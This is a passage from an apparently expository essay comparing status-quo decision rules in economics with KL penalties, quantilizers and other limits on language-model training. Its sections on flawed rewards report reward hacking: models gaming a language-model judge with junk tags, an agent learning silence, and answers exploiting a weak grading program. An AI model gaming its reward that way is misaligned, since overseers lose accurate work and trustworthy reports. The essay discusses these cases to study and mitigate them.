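Even a small limit on losses can have a large effect on prices. Savochkin modeled a market with two investors, one of whom would accept being at most 2% worse off than with cash if the risky asset's returns were lower than expected. At a volatility close to that of the US stock market, this limit raised the risky asset's extra expected return from about 4% to about 7%. The effect disappeared at very low volatility, where the asset was almost as safe as cash, and at very high volatility, where holding none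 of the asset meant giving up too much potential gain.

### The same rules in machine learning

Two of these rules have the same form as rules for learning a policy from past records. This comparison is based on the formulas, not on a source. Each model in an uncertainty set assigns a probability to everything that might happen under a policy, so it corresponds to a prior, and average return corresponds to expected utility.

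| Rule in economics | Rule in machine learning |
|---|---|
| Bewley: leave the status quo only for an option that is better under every prior | Petrik and colleagues: leave the baseline only for a policy whose smallest gain over the models is above zero |
| Savochkin: maximise expected utility under the leading prior, keeping a fraction $k$ of the default's expected utility under every other prior | Laroche and colleagues: maximise return in the estimated model, staying within ζ of the baseline's return under every model in the set |

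The first match is easy to see if we rewrite Bewley's test as

$$\min_{p\in P}\big[U_p(a)-U_p(b)\big]>0$$

The left-hand side is the guaranteed improvement, with priors in place of models. If the set contains every possible prior, the smallest average gain equals the smallest gain in any one state. In that case, only E passes, as in the original warehouse example.

The rules differ in how they treat the options that pass. Bewley's rule leaves D and E unranked, whereas guaranteed improvement picks E, because its smallest average gain is 1.2 and D's is 0.4. Guaranteed improvement ranks every option but violates independence, which Bewley's incomplete preferences satisfy, as Echenique and colleagues note.

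In the second match, the criterion behind SPIBB is

$$\max_\pi\ \rho(\pi,\hat M)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \rho(\pi,M)\ \ge\ \rho(\pi_b,M)-\zeta\ \text{ for every } M\in\Xi$$

The tolerance here is a fixed amount, whereas Savochkin's is a fraction. If a designer multiplies every reward by ten, the same ζ becomes ten times stricter, while the fraction's effect doesn't change. Adding 10 to every utility doesn't change the effect of ζ, but it makes the fraction easier to satisfy. A would average 14.8 against B's 15.6, or 95%, so it would pass at $k$ = 0.9, where it failed before. Savochkin avoids this problem by giving the worst possible outcome a utility of 0. A designer whose rewards have no natural lowest value would find a fixed tolerance easier to interpret.

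An economist's set of priors describes what somebody believes, while an uncertainty set in machine learning is estimated from data and shrinks as records accumulate. Inertia is therefore easier to defend in machine learning, because it can be temporary. But if the baseline never tries an action, it produces no data about that action, and the caution can be permanent.

### A treatment of uncertain value

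Suppose a treatment costs 50 for each unit of health it adds, and health planners know only that a unit is worth between 20 and 100. Compared with refusing the treatment, adopting it gains between −30 and 50 per unit. In *Online Appendix I to "Economic Evaluation under Ambiguity and Structural Uncertainties"*, Andrews works out what three rules recommend in such problems.

Under expected utility, the planners adopt the treatment if its average value under their prior is above the cost of 50. Under minimax regret, they adopt it because the midpoint of the range, 60, is above the cost, so the largest possible regret is smaller from adopting (30) than from refusing (50). Under maximin, they refuse it because its lowest possible value, 20, is below the cost.

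The inertia rule also leads to refusal if the planners' set includes a prior that puts nearly all the weight on 20. It gives the same result as maximin here because Andrews counts the status quo as worth 0 in every state.

Suppose hospitals already use the treatment. Under inertia, they keep it, because dropping it would lose 50 per unit if health is worth 100. Two regions with the same patients, costs and evidence could therefore keep making opposite choices. Under minimax regret, both would use the treatment. Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for credible policy choice under uncertainty*, favours that criterion for public policy, where credible evidence often establishes only a range of possible effects.

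Planners might reply that causing a loss is worse than missing a benefit, but they can then decide how much worse and weight losses accordingly. If losses from a change count double, the largest regret from adopting it is 60, and planners using minimax regret would also refuse it. At any weight below 5/3, they would still adopt it. Inertia requires no weight, but planners using it would refuse the change even if a unit of health could be worth anything from 49 to 1,000.

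### A stricter test and a looser one

Echenique and colleagues study a more demanding rule, which they call twofold. The chooser leaves the status quo only if the new option's worst expected utility is higher than the status quo's best:

$$\min_{p\in C} U_p(a)\;>\;\max_{p\in D} U_p(b)$$

The sets of priors $C$ and $D$ can differ. For example, a hospital could judge a new treatment against a wider range of possibilities than it uses for the current one. If a set of priors lies inside both $C$ and $D$, any option that passes the twofold test also passes Bewley's test with that set.

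In the warehouse, E averages between 6.8 and 12.2, and B between 5.6 and 10.4. E's lowest average is below B's highest, so the manager keeps B, even though E is better in both states. When both options use the same set, this is the kind of comparison used in the common safety test that Petrik and colleagues criticised. The twofold rule and Bewley's rule agree if the status quo has the same value in every state, as refusing the treatment does, because its best and worst values are then equal.

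Echenique and colleagues consider someone who knows the range of results each option can produce but cannot work out how those results depend on the state of the world. They apply the rule to auctions in which the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid. Bidding what the item is worth to you is never worse than any other bid, but people often bid something else. A bidder could make this mistake by reasoning as if rivals will bid less when the bidder bids more.

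The twofold rule makes more sense when the designer has only a separate range of results for each policy and cannot tell which results go together. A designer who can run both policies through the same model can match the results, so the rule would waste useful information.

*Hoping for the best while preparing for the worst* (Bardier, Dong-Xuan and Nguyen, 2024) proposes a looser test, in which one option ranks above another if its worst case and its best case are both better. This settles more choices than either Bewley's rule or the twofold rule, but it doesn't guarantee that the higher-ranked option has the higher average under every probability considered. Suppose the warehouse now runs a policy that earns 3 if demand holds steady and 11 if the supplier fails, and B is the proposed replacement. The current policy averages between 4.6 and 9.4, and B between 5.6 and 10.4, so the test ranks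 B higher. But if the probability of steady demand is 0.2, B averages 5.6 and the current policy averages 9.4.

### When the evidence favours staying

People also stay with the status quo because the evidence supports it, which requires no special rule. In *Rational Status Quo*, Gilboa and Wang (2018) begin with a woman who goes to work each morning without considering whether to quit. If she did consider it, she would probably decide to stay, so skipping the calculation saves effort. They ask which patterns of staying and leaving could come from a rational response to evidence.

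In their model, a person has one theory, $t_0$, under which the status quo is the best choice, and a number of rival theories. Each theory gives a probability to every type of event the person might observe. The person stays as long as, for every rival theory $t$,

$$\Pr(\text{evidence}\mid t_0)\ \ge\ d_t\,\Pr(\text{evidence}\mid t)$$

where $d_t$ is at most 1, and a lower value makes it harder for the rival theory to win.

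For example, suppose a company believes that its supplier is the best available and misses 10% of deliveries. The rival theory is that the supplier has become unreliable and misses 30%. With $d$ = 1, the company leaves after one missed delivery. With $d$ = 0.05, it stays after two misses in a row, because 0.01 is more than 0.05 × 0.09 = 0.0045, and leaves after three, because 0.001 is less than 0.05 × 0.027 = 0.00135. A Bayesian can read $d$ as a ratio of prior probabilities, so the company would behave the same way without an anchor if it started out thinking the rival theory one twentieth as probable as its own.

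Under the model, if a run of missed deliveries makes the company leave, more missed deliveries can't bring it back. When every $d$ is 1, two separate bodies of evidence that each favour staying must also favour it together.

Gilboa and Wang also defend some people who follow defaults. Many employees accept whichever pension plan is the default, which can be sensible even though behavioural economists often treat it as a mistake. If the default is the plan that most similar employees chose, it is evidence of what suits them. When the default changes from plan X to plan Y, a sensible employee might move from X to Y. A move from X to a third plan is harder to explain, though not impossible. With health plans, a new default that covers a certain disease may suggest that the disease has become more common, and a cautious employee might respond by choosing a plan with even better cover. The defence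 fails if the earlier employees also accepted their default without thinking, because their choices are then little evidence of which plan is best.

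## The case for staying near a trusted policy when the goal may be wrong

The rules so far protect against mistakes about how the world works but assume the utilities are correct. For an AI system, the reward may also be wrong. A company that trains a language model wants helpful and accurate answers, but training can only maximise a score, which is a proxy for what the company wants. The score may come from a program that checks answers, another language model that acts as a judge, or a reward model, which is a network trained to predict which of two answers people prefer.

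A model can get much worse while its score rises. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues trained a small version of Qwen 2.5 on school mathematics problems, with another language model as the judge. The training cut the share of test problems the model solved from 37.5% to 1.9%. In a similar run with an even smaller model, the answers filled up with brackets and made-up HTML tags, which led the judge to score them highly.

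Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true utility and X is the error. The error is usually small for ordinary answers, because people built and tested the score on similar answers. But training favors answers with a high U, whether that comes from a large V or a large X. If the errors were only random noise, the result would be less good than expected, an effect called the optimizer's curse. The result can be worse than the starting point when whatever raises X also lowers V, as when a model learns to write brackets instead of solving the problem.

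Guaranteeing improvement over a baseline doesn't protect against a flawed reward, because the guarantee measures improvement with that same reward. Maximising expected utility can handle the problem in principle, if the designer puts a prior on the possible errors and maximises the average value over that prior. But the designer then has to think of the possible errors in advance. The alternative is to limit how far the new policy's behaviour can depart from that of a policy people already trust.

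### A penalty for leaving the reference policy

For language models, the usual limit is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. If the reference policy gives response y to a prompt with probability $\pi_0(y)$, and the new policy gives it with probability $\pi(y)$, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

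The divergence is zero when the policies are identical, and large when the new policy often gives responses that the reference policy almost never gives. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[R(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

where R is the reward and β is the weight of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the best policy. Setting the derivative for each response to zero gives $R(y)-\beta(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}+1)+\lambda=0$, where the constant λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for π(y) gives

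$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y)\,\exp\!\big(R(y)/\beta\big)$$

For example, suppose the reference policy gives an honest answer 99% of the time and a trick answer 1% of the time. The honest answer scores 1 and is truly worth 1. The trick answer scores 3 and is truly worth 0.

| Penalty weight β | Chance of the trick answer | KL divergence in nats | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
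| Reference policy | 1% | 0 | 1.02 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 6.9% | 0.08 | 1.14 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 35.5% | 0.99 | 1.71 | 0.64 |
| 0.25 | 96.8% | 4.32 | 2.94 | 0.03 |

With a weak penalty, the policy mostly uses the trick. A strong penalty keeps the trick to about 7%, although the average true value is still slightly lower than at the start. The penalty works the same way whether or not the high score is an error, so if the second answer really were worth 3, a β of 1 would give up most of the possible gain.

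The formula looks like Bayes' rule, and *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets it that way, with the reference policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence. This prior is over responses rather than states of the world. The rule also differs from expected utility maximization, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, whereas it would not change which option maximizes expected utility.

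The choice of divergence matters. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) consider a limit on total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. A limit of 5 percentage points would let training raise the trick answer's probability by 5 points, however rare it was before. They prove that under such a limit, only the actions with the highest expected reward become more likely. KL divergence at least forbids anything the reference policy would never do, because the penalty would be infinite.

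### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a stricter limit in a 2016 paper. MIRI's announcement of the work, *New paper* (2015), describes an agent called a quantilizer, which ranks the actions in a trusted distribution by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q. The trusted distribution might give the probability that a person would take each action.

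Because the top fraction holds q of the total probability, picking only from it multiplies the probability of any action by at most 1/q. If D is the trusted distribution, Q the quantilizer and h(a) the harm from action a, which is never negative, then

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,h(a)\;\le\;\frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,h(a)$$

With q = 0.01, the expected harm is at most 100 times the trusted level. If the trusted distribution causes a disaster once in a million actions, the quantilizer causes one at most once in 10,000. It reaches that rate only if every disastrous action ranks in the top 1%. If disastrous actions are as common there as elsewhere, the rate stays at one in a million.

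Unlike a quantilizer, a KL penalty does not cap the factor by which an action's probability can rise. Raising a probability from one in a million to one in a hundred adds only about 0.08 nats to the divergence. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could not do this in one choice, because it can multiply a probability by at most 100. Over several choices, though, that factor compounds. If a disaster takes two steps and has a one-in-a-million chance under the trusted distribution, quantilizing each step separately could raise the chance to one in a hundred. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

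Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, works out when a quantilizer is the best choice. The true utility is the stated reward plus a hidden part that the designer left out. Carey assumes that the trusted demonstrations show what the reward omits, so that their average hidden loss is at most k. If the hidden part can only be a loss, the quantilizer's average true utility is at least its average stated reward minus k/q. With invented rewards and k = 2, this gives:

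| Policy | Average stated reward | Largest possible average hidden loss | Guaranteed average true utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation (q = 1) | 50 | 2 | 48 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 80 | 20 | **60** |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 90 | 200 | −110 |

If k were 5, imitation's guarantee would be 45, better than that of either quantilizer. Taylor and Carey prove that no strategy has a better guarantee than the best quantilizer (counting imitation as one), because all the hidden loss might lie in whichever action a strategy favours most. Choosing the best quantilizer is in effect maximin over the possible hidden rewards, with the trusted distribution limiting how bad they can be.

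If the hidden part can also be an unlimited gain, only pure imitation has a guarantee, because the demonstrations might combine large hidden losses with equally large hidden gains, and a quantilizer could keep the losses without the gains. The essay *when to use quantilization* argues that this case is the realistic one for a fully general, autonomous agent, whose actions have complicated long-term effects, but leaves open whether some narrower tasks fit Taylor's assumption.

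Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed rewards. In one, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward when its real task was to move forward. Ordinary reinforcement learning exploited the reward in all three, and the quantilizers performed better on the real objectives. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat imitation in the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including a pinball game that was the only task where the guarantee applied in theory.

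### Rewards with extreme errors

Kwa and colleagues prove that a KL penalty can fail completely when the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows. Suppose that under the baseline policy, the chance of a reward above t is 1/t², for t of at least 1. A policy that raises the chance of a reward above 1,000 from one in a million to one in a hundred increases the average reward by about 20, and its KL divergence from the baseline is 0.08 nats. A policy that raises the chance of a reward above a million to one in 100,000 also increases the average by about 20, but its KL divergence is only 0.00015 nats. By targeting still higher rewards, a policy can increase the average reward by any amount with almost no KL divergence.

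If the extreme rewards come from errors and not from true utility, the policy does no better than the one it started from, despite that increase in reward. With light-tailed rewards, a large increase in the average requires a large departure from the starting policy. If the chance of a reward above t falls as $e^{-t}$, for example, raising the average by 20 requires a KL divergence of at least 17 nats. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if true utility has no upper limit, and if it and the error are both light-tailed and independent, a weak enough penalty can raise true utility to any level. They doubt that utility and error are independent in practice.

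Quantilizers have this problem too. Kwa and colleagues study an agent that accepts only outcomes above some reward threshold, as a quantilizer with a small q does. If the error in the reward is independent of true utility and has a heavy enough tail, the cap on harm still holds, but the agent's average true utility approaches what it would be without selection as the threshold rises.

The evidence on real reward models is fairly reassuring. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, whose scores looked light-tailed. They also searched for strings of text that would get extreme scores from one of them. A policy that used the best string 1% of the time would have diverged from its starting model by 13.35 nats but raised its average reward by less than 0.03. A designer can also rule out extreme errors by capping the reward, although a capped reward can still be wrong.

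### A reference policy that only imitates

A KL penalty keeps the new policy close to the reference policy, which for a language model is only an imitation of what people write. Cohen and colleagues point out that a policy can be close to the imitation without being close to the people it imitates. If people never take some action, and both the imitator and the new policy take it 1% of the time, the new policy incurs no penalty, even though its divergence from the people is infinite.

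The problem is worst in new situations. A careful imitator that has never seen people in a situation can rule out little about what they would do there, and it should give simple patterns of behaviour more weight than complicated ones. "Do whatever earns the most reward" is a simple pattern. If the imitator gives it a probability of one in 1,000, a policy can switch to it permanently and add a total of 6.9 nats to its KL divergence from the imitator. Cohen and colleagues prove a general version of this for an idealised imitator. The added divergence depends on how simply one can describe the reward, the new situation and a few other quantities, and it grows extremely slowly with more training data.

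Another experiment tested for the same effect in Mixtral, an open language model. The trained agent played a teacher in a chat and received more reward the more positive the student's replies sounded. An empty reply counted as neutral and scored 0.5. When its total divergence from the original model was limited to 20 nats per chat, the agent learned to say nothing, and the student said nothing in return. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns, after which the original model would also have been likely to stay silent. With a limit of 10 nats, the agent was silent only part of the time. When a different language model compared transcripts, it preferred the original model's to the 10-nat agent's 84.7% of the time and to the 20-nat agent's 88.7% of the time. The 20-nat agent was silent more often in longer chats, where the same limit allowed less divergence per word, so a low divergence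 per word gives little assurance that an agent will behave like the original model.

Quantilizers have the same weakness. If the imitator's disaster rate in a new situation is one in 1,000, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could cause a disaster one time in ten.

Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator as a remedy. It keeps every plausible model of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models gives it. If three models give an action probabilities of 30%, 20% and 0%, the imitator uses 0%. The probabilities then add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks a person for help with the remaining probability. If the true model is among the plausible ones, any policy within a given KL limit of the imitator is also within that limit of the person. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version for large models.

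### A reference policy that is not good enough

The penalty limits excellent answers in the same way as answers that exploit flaws in the reward. If the reference policy gives the right answer to a hard problem one time in a million, and that answer earns a reward 1 higher than any other answer, training with β = 0.1 raises its probability to only about 2%.

One response is to periodically replace the reference with the current policy. When Ackermann and colleagues did this in a summarising task, it raised one small model's win rate against human-written summaries from 62.2% to 78.1%. Another model's win rate barely changed, going from 82.5% to 82.0%. In theory, i rounds give the same policy as a single round with β divided by i, because each round multiplies the probabilities by exp(R/β) again. In the experiments, though, lowering β instead did not work as well. Moving the reference also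 weakens the original reason for staying near it, since people may never have checked the later versions.

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, use a reference policy to correct the reward rather than to limit the agent. Their program trains a policy on the proxy reward, and a person compares its behaviour with the reference policy's. The reference policy can be weak, because it only has to provide a useful contrast. The program then learns a correction to the reward and trains again. Where the proxy ranked two runs wrongly, the correction tends to lower the reward for the worse run rather than raise it for the better one. In their tests on reward-hacking problems, the method matched or beat every alternative.

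### What a KL limit guarantees

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, study training in which a program accepts or rejects each answer. They call an accepted wrong answer a hack. If the program accepts a share $p_0$ of the reference policy's answers, and training starts there and follows the gradient exactly, the KL divergence K obeys

$$K\le\frac{1-p_0}{\beta},\qquad \big|\Pr(\text{hack})-\Pr\nolimits_{\text{ref}}(\text{hack})\big|\le\sqrt{K/2}$$

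A K of 0.02 therefore keeps the hack rate within 10 percentage points of the reference policy's. But if the program accepts 60% of answers at the start, guaranteeing a K that low requires a β of 20. At that weight, the best policy makes an accepted answer only about 5% more likely relative to a rejected one, so the model would hardly learn anything. With β = 0.1, K can be as high as 4, and the bound no longer limits the hack rate.

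The bound also doesn't show the direction of change, so a policy can stay close to the reference and still cheat more often. Moya and colleagues prove that no method that relies only on the program's verdicts can guarantee fewer hacks without also losing correct answers. Swapping the labels "correct" and "hack" on all the accepted answers would leave the training record unchanged, so a method that reduced hacks under one labelling would reduce correct answers under the other.

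Moya and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a small language model that had to replace digits according to given rules. The grading program checked only the last two digits, and every prompt contained a wrong answer whose last two digits were correct. They first trained the model on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% hacks and 40% answers the program would reject. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the program accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. They then added audits, which reveal whether an accepted answer is really correct, and a correction that makes the audited hacks less likely. Accuracy reached 97.2% when they audited every accepted answer and 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them.

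### Recipes without the penalty

In 2024, Cohen and colleagues wrote that all cutting-edge language models used a KL penalty. Ackermann and colleagues report that two later models, GLM-4.5 and Olmo, were trained without it on tasks where a fixed rule checks the answer. The penalty slows training, may not improve the result, and stops the model from moving far from its starting point. Kimi's developers kept it because it makes training more stable.

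Ackermann and colleagues propose a replacement called gradient regularisation. If J is the average reward and φ stands for the network's weights, training maximises

$$J(\phi)-\gamma\,\lVert\nabla_\phi J(\phi)\rVert^2$$

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. The second term penalises steepness, so training favours policies whose reward hardly changes when the weights change a little. The idea is that hacks are often narrow peaks, where a small change to the answer loses the high score. The policy can move as far from the reference as it likes.

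The table gives accuracy on the mathematics problems. The last row gives the share of answers that a language model preferred to a set of reference answers. Sizes are in billions of parameters.

| Source of reward and model size | Before | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge, 0.5 | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | **41.0%** |
| Language-model judge, 1.5 | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | **67.8%** |
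| Fixed rule, 0.5 | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | **56.2%** |
| Fixed rule, 1.5 | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | **75.7%** |
| Reward model, 3 | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | **59.2%** |

The KL penalty helped when the reward came from a judge or a reward model, and it was useless or harmful when the reward came from a fixed rule. This fits its purpose, since limiting behaviour is justified only if the reward is likely to be wrong. But the digit task shows that a fixed rule can be wrong too, so dropping the penalty means relying on the checking program to be correct.

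Gradient regularisation did best in every comparison in the table, although the models were small by current standards. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that it could fail badly if a reward has broad, flat regions that are wrong. The simplest case is a program that accepts every answer, which makes the reward perfectly flat and the penalty zero. In one of Moya and colleagues' simulations, the hack rate rose even with gradient regularisation.

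### What the state of the world reveals

Audits provide information about the true goal that the reward lacks. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) find in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* that the way people have left their surroundings also provides such information. In their example, Alice asks a household robot to go to a purple door but forgets to mention the fragile vase in the way. She has been walking around the room for some time without breaking the vase, which is evidence that she cares about it.

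An intact vase is stronger evidence that Alice cares about it if she could easily have broken it. If an Alice who didn't care would break the vase on half of her walks through the room, and an Alice who did care would break it on 1% of them, then an intact vase after one walk favours the hypothesis that she cares by about 2 to 1. After ten walks, it favours that hypothesis by more than 900 to 1. If a carpet looks the same whether or not she walks on it, the robot can learn almost nothing about her preferences from how it looks.

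Shah and colleagues' algorithm considers possible reward functions θ for Alice and assumes that she usually, though not always, chose actions that served them. For each θ it adds up the probabilities of all the histories that end in the state $s_0$ that the robot finds:

$$p(s_0\mid\theta)=\sum_{\text{histories ending in }s_0}p(\text{history}\mid\theta)$$

The method picks the reward parameters θ that make the observed state most probable, allowing for a prior, and adds the inferred reward to the one the human specified. In tests, the robot walked around a vase. It also inferred from a basket of apples that it should pick more, although nobody had given it a task.

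Unlike the baseline in the earlier rules, the present state serves here only as evidence about what the reward should be. The robot can still maximise expected reward, so it can make changes that people would want. In one test, a toy train needed a new battery to keep running. A penalty on side effects discouraged the robot from using up the battery, but Shah and colleagues' robot saw that Alice had already used one and put in another.

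The inference depends on knowing what people could have changed. An intact vase is evidence of Alice's wishes only if she could have broken it, so the algorithm needs an accurate model of the room. Shah and colleagues also had to choose by hand which features the reward could depend on. In their last test, the vase was far from any route Alice would have taken, so its survival was no evidence of her wishes. The robot broke it on the way to the door, while robots with side-effect penalties went around it. This failure occurs when the robot knows where Alice started. If it doesn't, it also considers starting points from which she might have broken the vase, so the intact vase is evidence again.

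## Whether anchored agents contradict themselves or can be exploited

A chooser who breaks the axioms of expected utility may give conflicting answers to what looks like the same question, and a trader could profit from the conflict. The anchored rules differ a good deal in how exposed they are to these problems. Minimax regret's rankings can depend on options that nobody chooses, guaranteed improvement has trouble with coin tosses, and the inertia rule can pass up gains.

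### Options that matter without being chosen

Minimax regret picks D in the warehouse table, but it picks E if policy A is no longer for sale, even though the manager was not going to use A. Without A, the highest utility in the first state drops from 24 to D's 18, so each remaining policy's regret in that state falls by 6.

| Option | Regret in state 1 | Regret in state 2 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
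| D | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| E | 4 | 3 | **4** |
| C | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| B | 6 | 4 | 6 |

The manager prefers D to E when A is for sale and E to D when it isn't, even though D and E are the same in both cases. This is called menu dependence. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) points out that no single ranking of the options can describe such an agent, so theorists have to list what the agent would pick from each menu.

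*Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (Halpern and Leung, 2013) describes a delivery robot that has fallen down stairs with 1,000 cupcakes. The fall broke either one cake, which the client will tolerate, or ten, which the client won't. Continuing is worth 10,000 in the first case and −10,000 in the second. Going back for new cakes is worth 0 in both cases, and checking the box first is worth 5,001 or −4,999. Checking has the lowest maximum regret, 4,999, so a robot that minimizes maximum regret checks. If a reckless action worth 20,000 or −20,000 is added, the robot doesn't take it, but the maximum regret from checking rises to 14,999 while that from continuing stays at 10,000. The robot therefore continues without looking in the box.

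Someone who understands the rule can exploit this. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (Anderson and Zachary, 2022) proves that if an option is the sole best in some state, a suitable decoy can make it the minimax-regret choice. In the original warehouse table, C's seller could offer a decoy policy that earns 0 if demand holds steady and 24 if the supplier fails. This adds 16 to every other policy's regret when the supplier fails. The largest regrets are then 16 for C, 19 for E, 20 for B, 21 for D, and 24 for both A and the decoy, so the manager buys C.

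Anderson and Zachary's concern is practical, because Britain's National Grid was using minimax regret every year to decide which network projects to start. In one of their examples, a planner considers three projects, X, Y and Z, whose costs don't affect one another. The planner builds only Y when all three are on the list, but builds both X and Y if Z is removed. The firm behind X could therefore lose a contract because Z was on the list, even though Z is never built.

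Measuring each option against the median result in each state, instead of the best, gives some protection, because one extreme decoy hardly moves a median. But Anderson and Zachary also show that few regret-based rules avoid menu dependence entirely. They consider rules that minimise a continuous function of the regrets, where more regret never improves an option's score. With at least three options, any such rule without menu dependence must be equivalent to minimising expected cost under some set of probabilities.

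Guaranteed improvement avoids the problem because an option's score depends only on that option and the baseline, B. The manager picks E whether or not A is for sale, and the decoy, whose smallest gain is −12, has no effect. The choice does depend on the baseline, and if A, C, D or E were the baseline, the manager would keep it. A seller who wants to influence the choice would have to get the baseline changed, which is probably harder than adding an item to a list.

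### What each rule gives up

The mathematician John Milnor began the study of such trade-offs. Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, examined which axioms the various rules for choosing without probabilities satisfy. Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, give a later version of the results, with six conditions that maximin and minimax regret share:

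- The rule ranks all the options on a menu, without circles.
- The names of the options and states don't matter.
- An option that is better in every state ranks higher.
- Tiny changes in the results don't cause sudden reversals.
- Listing the same state twice changes nothing.
- A coin toss between two equally ranked options is at least as good as either.

The rules also differ in whether they meet two further conditions. The first is that adding an option should not change how the others rank. The second is that the ranking should not depend on the chance that events will override the choice and produce the same result whichever option was picked. The last column of the table is derived here from the definition of guaranteed improvement.

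| Condition | Maximin | Minimax regret | Guaranteed improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding an option doesn't change how the others rank | Always | Only if the new option is not the sole best in any state | Always, if the baseline stays the same |
| A shared risk doesn't change the ranking | Only if its result is the same in every state | Always | Always, if the baseline shares the risk |
| The names of the options don't matter | Yes | Yes | No, because one of them is the baseline |

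Puppe and Schlag prove that maximin is the only rule that satisfies the six shared conditions and has its entries in the first two rows. They prove the same for minimax regret. So no rule can satisfy all six conditions and have "always" in both rows. Expected utility has "always" in both, but if it gives some states more weight than others, it breaks the condition about names. If it gives every state equal weight, it breaks the condition about listing a state twice, as when the manager split the supplier's failure into fire, strike and bankruptcy. Guaranteed improvement gets its two entries by treating one option as special. Whether that is a fault depends on whether there is a good reason to single it out.

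The proof also assumes that the possible results in different states overlap. If every result in a recession is worse than every result in a boom, a rule that ignores the recession can satisfy the same conditions as maximin.

Not all advocates of minimax regret regard menu dependence as a mistake. Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, uses it to identify ambiguity from behaviour. If adding an option changes how someone chooses among the others, that person has no single prior. But bidders can still manipulate a planner that uses minimax regret by submitting decoys.

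### The prior behind a minimax-regret choice

If the chooser may pick options at random, a minimax-regret choice also maximises expected utility under some prior. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* explains this with a game in which an imaginary opponent, Nature, picks the probabilities of the states to maximise the chooser's average regret. In equilibrium, Nature picks the least favourable prior, and the chooser minimises average regret under it. For a single prior, minimising average regret is the same as maximising expected utility.

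Suppose one option earns 10 in the first state and 0 in the second, and another earns 4 in both. The first option's regrets are 0 and 4, and the second's are 6 and 0. Picking the first with probability 0.6 makes the average regret 2.4 in either state, and no other mix has a lower maximum. Someone who maximizes expected utility is willing to mix two options only if their expected utilities are equal, so the implied probability p of the first state satisfies 10p = 4, which gives p = 0.4.

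Suppose a new option earns 0 in the first state and 9 in the second. The best mixture now picks the first option with probability 10/19 and the new one with probability 9/19, and no longer includes the option that always earns 4. The implied probability of the first state, p, satisfies 10p = 9(1 − p), so it rises to 9/19, or about 0.47, even though nobody has learned anything about the states.

The least favourable prior is therefore not a belief in the ordinary sense, and a designer can't defend minimax regret by saying that the agent "really" has a prior. Maximin has the same problem. In this example, any probability up to 0.4 supports its choice from the first menu, and only 9/19 supports its choice from the second, although maximin's ranking of any two options doesn't change with the menu.

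If an agent doesn't randomise, there may be no prior under which its choice minimises expected cost. In an example from Anderson and Zachary, the minimax-regret plan costs 4, 3 and 3 in three scenarios. One alternative costs 0, 5 and 2, and the other costs 5, 0 and 0. Choosing between the alternatives by coin toss would cost 2.5, 2.5 and 1 on average, which is less than the minimax-regret plan in every scenario. So whatever the probabilities of the scenarios, at least one alternative has a lower expected cost than the chosen plan.

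### Money pumps

Menu dependence can lead a chooser in a circle. Suppose three policies earn the following amounts:

| Policy | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Y | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Z | 3 | 0 | 1 |

X falls short of Y by at most 2, and Y falls short of X by as much as 3, so minimax regret picks X when only those two are available. By the same reasoning, it picks Y over Z, and Z over X. A trader can therefore offer an agent that holds Y three swaps, first to X, then to Z, then back to Y, for a fee of 0.1 each. The agent accepts all three and ends up with its original policy, 0.3 poorer.

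The pump works only if the agent considers each swap separately. If the agent instead used minimax regret to choose a single plan for responding to the trader, it would not agree to all three swaps, because refusing them all leaves it 0.3 better off in every state.

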